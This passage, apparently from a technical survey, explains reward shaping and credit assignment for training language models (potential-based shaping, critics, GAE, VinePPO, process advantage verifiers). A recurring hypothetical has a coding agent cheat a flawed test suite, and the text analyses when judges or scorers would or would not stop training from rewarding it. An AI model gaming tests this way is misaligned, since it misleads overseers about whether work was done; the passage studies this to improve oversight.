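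In the example of the flawed test suite, suppose a transcript judge catches 80% of cheats, gives them a zero, and never accuses an honest repair. The cheat now succeeds only when it passes the tests *and* escapes notice, which happens 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of the time. From a state worth 0.60, the exact scorer gives the cheating step −0.41. The sign changes once the judge catches more than about 37% of cheats. The scorer passes this penalty back to the step where the cheating began, which is useful, but the standard behind it came from the transcript judge. (Labels from people who approve or reject a step before its results are known would also bring in a standard of their own, and they would not come from the outcome judge at all.)

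A better judge can tell more runs apart, but some different runs will still look alike to it. Two members of Luo and colleagues' team labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched all 31 of those labels. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and excludes the eight runs on which the two people disagreed, which were presumably the difficult ones. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that rewards from an AI judge inherit that judge's blind spots. Adding more judges may help less than expected because their mistakes overlap. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models together were worth about as much as two independent votes. If all the judges overlook a form of cheating, it still passes 95% of the time, and the step that begins it still earns +0.35.

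## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the goal unchanged

Extra rewards for single steps can change what an agent learns to do. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that had to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

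Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four places in a row with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so an agent can gain 1 on each round trip and keep collecting it without ever reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move away fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

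### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule behind this remedy. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add to its reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, the four places have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. It places almost no demands on $\Phi$, which could be a careful estimate of progress, an out-of-date critic or a list of random numbers.

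The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards. If an attempt passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, they come to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its two ends.

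The agent does not choose $s_0$, so $\Phi(s_0)$ can't affect which policy is best. The other remaining term, for the last state, shrinks to zero if attempts go on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. If attempts end, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end. Klassen lists three conditions for $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for reasoning in text: there is a final state that yields no further reward, every policy reaches it with probability 1, and its potential is zero. A length limit on solutions satisfies the second condition.

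The same cancellation works from any state onwards and for any policy $\pi$, good or bad. Writing a prime for quantities under the shaped reward,

$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

and so the advantages do not change at all. Averaged over starting states, every policy's expected return drops by the same amount, the average of $\Phi(s_0)$. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies from best to worst, including the distances between them. This is more useful than the theorem about optimal policies alone, because no neural network can represent every policy. Whichever policy is the best that the network *can* represent remains so.

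*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward function preserve the policies derived from it, among other consequences, in finite environments with discounting. The optimal policies stay the same under any change that keeps the best actions best, even if it reorders the others. A Boltzmann policy, which takes each action with a probability that rises with its advantage, stays the same only under potential-based shaping and changes that average out over the random results of an action. For text, that leaves only potential-based shaping, because adding a step of text has no random results to average over.

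Skalse and colleagues also consider preferences between gambles over whole attempts, judged by expected return. These preferences stay the same if the reward is multiplied by a positive constant, if potential-based shaping is added with the same potential at every starting state, or if rewards change for transitions that never happen. Each policy is such a gamble, so these changes also preserve the ranking of policies. They leave the exact set of changes that preserve this ranking to future work. The condition about starting states matters when someone compares solutions to different problems. Shaping lowers every total for a problem by the potential at its starting state, so if that potential is 0.90 for one problem and 0.50 for another, their raw totals are no longer comparable. GRPO avoids this difficulty if it works on the totals, because it subtracts the average over solutions to the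 same problem, which cancels the constant.

### The four prefixes as potentials

The success rates from the three-step solution in the first section can serve as potentials. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero after the solution ends, the rewards are as follows.

| Transition | Change in potential | Shaping reward | Judge's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.50 → 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
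| Step 2 | 0.75 → 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Step 3 | 0.25 → 1.00 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| End of the solution | 1.00 → 0 | −1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | −0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |

The shaping rewards sum to −0.50, which is minus the potential of the problem. Suppose another solution starts with the same two steps but then goes wrong, so its last prefix has a potential of 0. Its shaping rewards are +0.25, −0.50, −0.25 and 0, which also sum to −0.50. The total rewards are +0.50 for the accepted solution and −0.50 for the rejected one, still 1 apart. The shaping rewards for a hundred-step solution to this problem would also sum to −0.50.

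Errors in the potentials also cancel. If five of the eight rollouts after step 2 had succeeded instead of two, the reward would have been −0.125 for step 2 and 0.375 for step 3, and the sum would have been the same. Shaping changes when the reward arrives. In the table, the net reward at the judge's verdict is 0 because the steps have already received the reward for it.

### Setting the last potential to zero

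The row for the end of the solution looks like bookkeeping, and it is easy to leave out. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what can happen then. An agent can finish in one of two places. The first pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the second pays 100 and has a potential of 10. Entering them earns $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$ respectively, so the agent prefers the worthless place whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Grześ had earlier suggested paying no shaping reward on the final move, but that only shifts the problem back a step, to the potentials of the places just before the end. The potential itself has to be zero. (Klassen's bicycle gets away with a potential of 9 at the goal because it has only one place to finish.)

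For written solutions, the damage depends on how accurate the potential is. An exact potential for a finished text equals the judge's score. If a developer leaves this final potential in place, the judge's score counts twice. The accepted solution above then gets 1 + 1.00 − 0.50 = 1.50, and the rejected one still gets −0.50. The gap between them doubles and their order stays the same, but the doubled reward counts for more relative to any other term in the objective, such as a penalty for length.

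A wrong potential does more harm. Suppose one approach passes 60% of the time and the scorer gives its finished solutions an average of 0.50, while a flashier approach passes 50% of the time and averages 0.90. Before subtracting the constant common to both, their expected totals are 1.10 and 1.40, so training favours the approach that fails more often. Setting the last potential to zero returns the totals to 0.60 and 0.50, and training favours the first approach again.

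Grześ adds that *any* state where an attempt stops counts as an end, including one where a time limit cuts it off. For example, a language model might hit its length limit halfway through a promising proof, at a prefix with a potential of 0.80. Without the final subtraction, the attempt would keep 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30. The subtraction brings this down to −0.50, the same as for any other failure. The prefix can still have a potential of 0.80 in attempts that continue past it.

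### Whether other forms of reward are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, for a designer who knows nothing about how actions lead from state to state, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to be safe in every possible environment and with every original reward. Jenner and colleagues prove the converse under a weaker assumption. Their version allows the designer to know that some transitions are impossible, provided that wherever a state could lead to two different next states, different actions could bring them about. Their proof covers attempts that never end, with discounting and bounded rewards.

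In a single known environment, many other rewards are also harmless. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, adding a bonus of 0.3 for the wrong answer still leaves the right answer best. If the right answer scored only 0.2, the same bonus would make the wrong answer best. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that every nontrivial environment has harmless rewards that do not come from a potential with the proper conditions at the end.

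The conditions at the end are especially important for text, because a prefix contains its own history and so only one path leads to it. For any step rewards, we can therefore define the potential of a prefix as the sum of the rewards given so far. With $\gamma = 1$, every step reward is then a difference between two potentials. Jenner and colleagues point out the same thing for graphs in which at most one path connects any two states. So for text, any step rewards fit the formula $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and only the final subtraction, which removes the running total, keeps the goal unchanged. Potential-based intrinsic motivation, a method that Forbes and colleagues describe, gives whatever bonuses the designer likes during an attempt and subtracts them all on the last step.

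### Shaping as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) offers an explanation of how shaping can have an effect without changing the goal. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for each combination of state and action. After each move, the algorithm shifts the entry for the state and action it just used towards the reward it received plus the best entry for the next state.

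Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts out with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. After a move with reward $r$, the shaped learner corrects its entry in proportion to the error

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and the other learner in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

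These are the same number, so if the two learners have the same experiences, their tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. If they choose actions by comparing entries within a state, as the usual rules do, they choose with the same probabilities. The potential works as a starting guess that experience gradually corrects.

The proof assumes a table and a fixed potential. A language model has no such table, and GRPO and PPO adjust its probabilities directly, but a similar result holds. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, the shaped return from prefix $s_t$ onwards is the final score minus $\Phi(s_t)$. Subtracting a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the next step, is a standard way to reduce noise in such algorithms and leaves the expected update unchanged. As long as each step's credit includes all the rewards after it, shaping pushes the policy in the same direction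 on average as the judge's score alone.

### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

Potentials can depend on actions as well as states, with the extra reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$. This lowers each action-value by $\Phi(s,a)$, which differs from one action to another, so the agent has to add it back before comparing them. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) gives the corrected rule, which is to choose the action with the highest $Q'^*(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$. If $\Phi(s,a)$ equals the optimal action-value, for example, every shaped action-value is zero, and a learner that leaves out the correction cannot tell the actions apart.

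Potentials may also change while the agent learns. Behboudian and colleagues recount a result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko from 2012, which uses the reward

$$\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

The subscripts mark when the agent reaches each state, $t$ for $s$ and $t+1$ for $s'$. Each state still enters the sum twice with the same value, so everything cancels as before. If a designer instead credited a prefix with 0.75 on arrival and, after an update to the scorer, deducted only 0.60 on departure, 0.15 would be left over. Scoring each whole solution with one copy of the scorer avoids this, even if the scorer's weights change before the next batch.

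In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions by learning a potential over states and actions from arbitrary advice. They argued that this would not change the optimal policy if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later showed that the argument was wrong because the action-values are off by the current potential, not the initial one. They tested the method on a two-by-two grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The learner did not settle on the shortest route, even with much more exploration, but it did once they applied the right correction. However, the corrected method learned more slowly with good advice than a learner with no advice.

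A value estimate that the agent is still learning is the kind of potential that comes closest to a critic or a regularly updated PRM. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use $\Phi(s) = \eta\max_a Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the learner's current table and $\eta$ sets the strength. They prove that learning converges, with the optimal policy intact, if

$$-1 < \eta < \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

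They also prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not carry over. The range for positive $\eta$ is narrow, ending at about 0.005 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and vanishing as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This proof is therefore of little use for training without discounting, although the cancellation within a single attempt still holds.

### The best possible potential

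Klassen notes that the optimal value function $V^*$, the return to expect from each state under the best possible policy, would make an ideal potential. With $\Phi = V^*$, the expected shaped reward for an action is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

When the potential is the optimal value function, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, and the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is zero. An agent that considers only its next reward will then act optimally, because the potential already accounts for future rewards.

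Nobody knows $V^*$ before solving the task, so Adamczyk and colleagues use a running estimate. Even a rough estimate can help. Ng and colleagues used a grid on which a move succeeds 80% of the time, and estimated the number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8. Adamczyk and colleagues say such potentials greatly speed up training.

For written mathematics, $V^*$ would make a poor step score. A perfect writer could follow nearly any blunder with a correction and the right answer, so nearly every prefix would have a value of 1 and nearly every step would get a reward of 0. Step scorers instead estimate the value under an actual policy, which makes the reward for a step its advantage under that policy. A learner that looks one step ahead then picks the step that most raises the policy's expected score. Choosing steps this way improves on the policy but isn't necessarily optimal.

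For the coding agent with the flawed test suite, the "optimal" choice is the one most likely to pass the tests, even if it is a cheat. An honest repair passes 60% of the time and the cheat passes 95% of the time, so $V^*$ before the choice is 0.95. With $V^*$ as the potential, the step that begins the cheat earns 0 and the honest step earns −0.35. A learner that considers only the next step's reward will therefore cheat straight away, without first having to discover that cheating scores higher.

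### A safeguard that works in both directions

The theorem means that a PRM's errors cannot change which policies are best, as long as its scores enter training as potentials and the final potential is zero. Used this way, a PRM that is badly wrong about geometry or overrates long sentences can only make learning slower or noisier.

The same property stops a good scorer from correcting the judge. Suppose people who understand the coding task train the scorer, and it scores any prefix that begins the cheat at 0.10. The state before the choice and the prefix that begins the honest repair both have a potential of 0.60.

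| | Reward for the first step | Expected reward from then on | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | 0 |
| Cheat | 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50 | 0.95 − 0.10 = +0.85 | +0.35 |

The cheat receives a large penalty immediately, but the penalty is cancelled when the verdict arrives. Its total reward therefore exceeds the honest repair's by 0.35, the same as without the scorer. The previous section's argument depended on where a scorer's labels come from. Here the labels come from people who can judge more accurately than the test suite, and the optimal policy still cheats. To change that, a developer must either improve the judge or add a reward that doesn't cancel, which would let the scorer's errors affect the optimal policy along with its correct assessments.

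### Why training can still end somewhere else

These results concern how policies rank. Training starts from one policy, takes noisy steps and stops when the budget runs out, without trying every policy. Two runs can therefore end at quite different policies even if their rewards rank all policies the same way.

Wiewiora's equivalence gives one reason to expect this, because starting guesses matter a great deal in tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the guesses are too low, the number of steps needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are optimistic and actions have predictable results, it grows only polynomially. A potential can make the starting guesses either too low or optimistic.

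Experiments on Atari games support this. Adamczyk and colleagues trained agents on 40 games for 10 million steps each, with and without their shaping. With shaping, the typical score rose from about 45% to 60% of human level. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubled in five, and fell in six. These per-game counts somewhat overstate the benefit, since they use the best of six shaping strengths for each game. The best strength overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the limit in their proof, so the theory does not explain the gain.

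Forbes and colleagues report a case in which protecting the optimum was a hindrance. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game with such rare rewards that agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar screens, though agents given this bonus have been known to seek out danger for the sake of novelty. They converted the bonus into optimum-preserving form with three existing methods, and none of the resulting agents outperformed one trained on the plain bonus. An agent trained with their own method, which uses the agent's critics to adjust the bonus only where it would change which action is best, did outperform it.

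Common training practices can also break the cancellation. If a developer replaces negative rewards with zero, for example, the shaping rewards for the three-step solution become +0.25, 0, +0.75 and 0, which sum to +1.00. A solution that repeatedly stumbles and recovers can collect more, like the bicycle. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, examines whether the guarantees still hold when training uses stored experience, critics that learn from their own predictions, or rescaled rewards.

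The result also depends on how far ahead the learner looks. The knowledgeable scorer gives its penalty of 0.50 as soon as the learner starts to cheat, but the offsetting reward arrives only with the verdict, perhaps fifty steps later. A learner that credits each step with all the rewards that follow will count both and learn to cheat. One that counts only the next reward will learn the honest repair, and one that heavily discounts later rewards may too. If the scorer had instead rewarded the cheat and penalized honest repairs, the same short-sightedness would have encouraged cheating.

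## Using outcome-trained scores to assign credit in language models

PPO and GRPO both train a language model by policy gradient. They sample solutions, give each step a credit, and adjust the model's weights to make steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. The average update is

$$g = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t C_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

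where $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make step $a_t$ more likely, and $C_t$ is the credit for that step. The simplest credit is the final score $R$ itself. Critics, PRMs and rollouts are all ways of choosing a better $C_t$.

### The critic as a baseline

Suppose a policy solves an easy problem nine times in ten. With $C_t = R$, every step in the nine right solutions gets a credit of 1, and every step in the wrong one gets 0. The updates are in the right direction on average, but most of them reinforce whatever the policy wrote. Subtracting 0.9 from every score changes the credits to +0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure. The average squared credit, a rough measure of the noise, falls from 0.90 to 0.09.

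This subtraction leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline $b(s)$, the number subtracted, doesn't depend on the step chosen:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so the baseline's contributions cancel. A critic that rates every prefix 0.3 too high therefore makes training noisier but doesn't change the average update. GRPO uses the mean score of a group of solutions as one baseline for the whole text, while a critic gives a separate baseline for each prefix.

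### Bootstrapping and its bias

Even with a perfect baseline, the credit $R - V^\pi(s_t)$ depends on chance in every later step. A good second step gets negative credit if the policy gets the arithmetic wrong in the ninth. PPO can reduce this noise by bootstrapping, which means replacing the final score with the critic's prediction for the next prefix. The credit is then $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate. This equals the advantage if the critic is exact. Otherwise, more data won't fix the credit, because the error in $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ depends on which step the policy took and so doesn't cancel as an error in the baseline would.

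Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method by John Schulman and colleagues, blends the two kinds of credit with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $k$ more steps follow step $t$, the credit works out to

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda^{l-1}\,\hat V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^k R - \hat V(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the sum is zero and the critic is only a baseline. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 50 steps to go, the final score has a weight of $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, and the critic's predictions have the remaining 92%.

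GAE is the same as adding shaping rewards with $\hat V$ as the potential and then discounting later rewards by $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ controls how much later rewards count toward a step's credit. With the well-informed scorer from the previous section and a verdict 50 steps after the cheat begins, the cheating step's credit is $-0.50 + 0.85\lambda^{50}$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ below about 0.989. An ordinary critic would not keep penalizing the step, because it learns from the test suite's verdicts.

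### Testing a critic against rollouts

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured how accurate critics are in practice. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH problems, sampled 256 rollouts from each solution prefix they tested, and treated the success rates as the true values. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only about 65%. The critic often gave high values to prefixes with little chance of success and low values to promising ones. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic gave the best one the highest value little more often than chance for most of training.

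The critic had scored well on the usual check, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that a critic predicts. Its scores were between 0.7 and 0.9. This may be because much of the variation is between easy and hard problems, so a critic can score well by recognising the problem even if it can't rank the steps. The critic was also less accurate later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it memorised common openings and generalised poorly to the more varied text that follows.

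VinePPO replaces the critic with nine fresh rollouts from each step and uses the change in the success rate as the step's credit. Despite the small sample, 70% to 90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the truth, presumably because most prefixes were either nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail. The errors are also random, so they average out over training.

Kazemnejad and colleagues kept everything else the same, including settings they had tuned for PPO. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods on both GSM8K and MATH, with both DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7B model and five times as long for the 1.1B model. But VinePPO needed so many fewer rounds that it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the 7B model and one-third for the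 1.1B model. It also had higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy.

The comparison is strong evidence that those critics assigned credit badly and that better credit assignment helps. It is weaker evidence about current training, because the models were small and their solutions short. A long chain of reasoning has more steps to sample from and more text left to generate after each step, so rollouts take far more compute.

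### Paying a policy its own advantages

Suppose a developer has accurate advantages for the current policy and pays them out as rewards for single steps, with weight $\alpha$, on top of the final score. A step's expected credit is then $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi$. Since $Q^\pi = V^\pi + A^\pi$,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s) + (1+\alpha)\,A^\pi(s,a)$$

The term $V^\pi(s)$ doesn't depend on the step, so it is a baseline and drops out of the average update. This leaves $(1+\alpha)A^\pi$, the credit from the final score alone multiplied by a constant, so the direction of the gradient doesn't change.

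For example, when half of the coding agent's attempts cheat, the honest step has an advantage of −0.175 and the cheating step +0.175. Paying these out with $\alpha = 1$ turns them into −0.35 and +0.35. Training pushes towards the cheat twice as hard, much as it would with a higher learning rate. (Any penalty for drifting away from the starting model now counts for relatively less, which is one way the bonus can still matter.)

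A step's expected credit is the same whether or not it includes the bonuses for later steps. A policy's own advantages average to zero at every prefix, so the expected sum of those bonuses is zero.

In *Rewarding Progress*, a 2024 study from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues conclude that using a policy's own advantages is no improvement on outcome rewards, and they count VinePPO as an example of this approach. VinePPO's gains over PPO are compatible with the algebra, which concerns average updates with exact advantages. Kazemnejad and colleagues achieved those gains by replacing PPO's inaccurate advantage estimates with unbiased ones.

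### Whether outcome scores make learning harder

If training receives only final scores, it might seem to need vastly more data than if it received a true reward for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. Each attempt in their setting has $H$ steps, each step has a true reward, and the final score is the sum of those rewards. The learner sees the steps and the final score but not the separate rewards. It fits a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded scores as closely as possible, by least squares. For any policy $\pi$, the expected total under the fitted rewards then differs from the true expected total by at most a constant times

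$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that produced the data does. Any algorithm that requires step rewards can use the fitted ones.

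Jia and colleagues summarise this by saying that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in $H$. Those factors can be large. To keep the bound fixed, $n$ must grow with $H^3$, which is 125,000 for 50 steps. But this growth rate is an upper limit that a better proof might lower, and many had expected exponential growth.

The result is surprising because errors can cancel within a sum. A fitted function might overrate step 3 by 0.4, underrate step 4 by 0.4, and still match every score. The proof uses states that many routes pass through to show that such errors can't do serious damage. If several routes lead into a state and several lead out, the data contain many combinations of them, and errors that cancel in one combination will show up in another.

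The theorem assumes that the attempts are drawn independently from one fixed policy before learning begins, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that $C$ is not too large. The last condition is a serious problem for text, because only one route leads to each prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the states are prefixes, covering states and actions essentially means covering whole trajectories. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to write each step of a 50-step solution, $C$ is at least $1.5^{50}$, or more than 600 million, and the bound guarantees very little.

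Jia and colleagues' definition of process supervision also limits what their theorem can show about oversight, because the step rewards are parts of the final score. A human grader who objects to "2 days in a day" in a solution with the right answer is applying a separate standard that isn't part of any final score. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) instead defines process supervision as extra labels for whether each step is valid. Without these labels, the learner can detect invalid steps only through differences in outcomes. The theorem therefore addresses how efficiently a learner can use one standard, but leaves open what a second standard would add.

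### Advantages under a different policy

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of *any* policy $\mu$, good or bad, can replace the original reward without changing which policy is best. The reason is easy to see for text. The value of a finished solution is its final score, so the advantages along a solution add up to

$$\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t\left[V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)\right] = R - V^\mu(s_0)$$

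The intermediate values all cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so solutions to a problem keep the same ranking. If the developer has only an estimate of $A^\mu$, the possible loss grows with the estimate's error, the number of steps, and how poorly the estimate's training data cover what policies might do.

A small example from their paper, restated here as a math problem, shows the cancellation. Suppose the problem can be approached with algebra or geometry, and the judge gives partial credit. Algebra scores 1 with a good finish and 0 with a bad one. Geometry scores 2/3 with a good finish and 1/2 with a bad one. The policy $\mu$ starts with algebra and would finish either approach badly.

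| Approach | Advantage of the first step | Advantage of a good finish | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometry | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The first step seems to favour geometry, because $\mu$ would have failed after the algebraic opening. A good finish makes up the difference, and the advantages sum to exactly the true scores because $\mu$ scores 0 on this problem. Jia and colleagues use this example to prove that rewarding steps with action-values instead of advantages can make the worse approach look best.

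### Process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues wanted step rewards that would do more than multiply the gradient by a constant, so they computed advantages under a separate policy, which they call the prover. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict these advantages. It enters training through what they call the effective reward for a step:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

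where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Setlur and colleagues don't intend the bonus as a check on the quality of the reasoning. They argue that step rewards should help a policy find right answers, even if it has to write repetitive or incorrect steps on the way.

A prover helps when the policy can start a solution well but can't finish it. If the policy fails from nearly every prefix, its own advantages are close to zero, so they don't reward a good first step. A somewhat better prover may succeed only from the good step, so its advantages can distinguish that step from a bad one. A prover's advantages are also close to zero if it is so strong that it recovers from bad steps too, or so weak that it fails from every step.

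The paper's main candidates are best-of-$K$ provers. Such a prover samples $K$ solutions from the base policy and succeeds if any of them is right. If the base policy succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. (This is also the average hard label from $K$ rollouts, so a scorer trained on hard labels estimates the value function of a best-of-$K$ prover.) The right $K$ depends on how well the base policy already does:

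| Base policy's success rate before and after a step | Its own advantage | Best-of-4 advantage | Best-of-32 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Setlur and colleagues give a theorem for an idealised training rule with exact advantages. They say the prover helps more when its advantages vary widely across the steps the policy tends to write, and less when they conflict too strongly with the policy's advantages. A prover weaker than the policy can meet both conditions.

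The first test of the idea was a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols within a string of ten. The network received a reward only for the complete sequence. With a prover of middling strength, the network reached perfect accuracy in 350 rounds of training, while training on the final reward alone was ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong helped little.

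### Credit for one step at a time

The sum of a prover's advantages can't change which solution is best, but the effective reward credits each step with its own advantage under the prover and not with the bonuses that follow. This is because Setlur and colleagues derive the gradient with the distribution of prefixes held fixed at what the current policy produces. The bonuses therefore don't cancel across steps, and the shaping guarantee doesn't apply.

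The algebra and geometry example shows how this can go wrong. If the policy has already learned to finish both approaches well, starting with algebra has an effective reward of $1 + 0$, and starting with geometry has $2/3 + \alpha/2$. When $\alpha$ is above 2/3, training favours geometry, even though it scores lower. Setlur and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ and $\alpha = 3$ in their two reinforcement learning experiments. Final accuracy improved in both, and for most values between 0.5 and 6, so this problem didn't appear there. The 2/3 threshold is also specific to this example, which Jia and colleagues built to make a different method fail. Still, the good results come from particular provers and problems, and don't guarantee the same elsewhere.

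The missing guarantee can help oversight as well as harm it. Suppose the prover in the coding-agent example always attempts honest repairs and passes the tests 60% of the time. Given code that begins the cheat, it tries to turn the code back into a real repair and passes only 20% of the time. The cheating step has a prover advantage of −0.40, while the honest step has 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the effective reward is $0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55$ for the cheat and 0.60 for the honest step. Training would now favour the honest repair, although every label still comes from the flawed test suite.

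It would do so only because this prover is bad at finishing cheats. A prover better at finishing cheats than repairs would give the cheat a bonus. The test results don't show which kind of prover the developer has, so someone would have to use other evidence to select a prover for its honesty. Setlur and colleagues chose provers by how much the provers improved accuracy on mathematics problems, and did not try selecting them for honesty.

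### Results with Gemma models

Setlur and colleagues tested PAVs on MATH with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they used beam search without changing the models' weights. Beam search samples several next steps from each partial solution and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring results. Suppose one partial solution's success probability has just dropped but is still higher than that of another, which has just improved a great deal. Ranking by success probability alone favors the one that dropped, but with the advantage added to the score, the search may keep the one that improved.

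Beam search with PAVs was over 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with an ORM, and it was 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. Part of this gain comes from searching step by step. Using the PAV only to choose among complete solutions from the 9B model improved accuracy over the ORM by about 4%. The prover's advantages also contributed, since beam search with success probabilities alone needed about eight times as much compute as beam search with PAVs.

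The strongest prover was rarely the best. For the 2B model, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the three models served as one another's provers, the 27B model improved more with the 9B model as its prover than with itself.

For the best-of-4 result, Setlur and colleagues improved the search by combining existing predictions in a different way. They calculated the prover's success rates by putting the base policy's predicted success rates into the formula $1-(1-p)^K$, which required no additional judge or labels.

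The reinforcement learning experiments used only the 2B and 9B models. Training with PAVs was 5 to 6 times more sample-efficient than training on outcomes alone, and produced models that were about 7% more accurate. The 2B model was the best prover for both. The policies being trained soon became stronger than the provers, but PAVs that predicted the provers' advantages kept helping.

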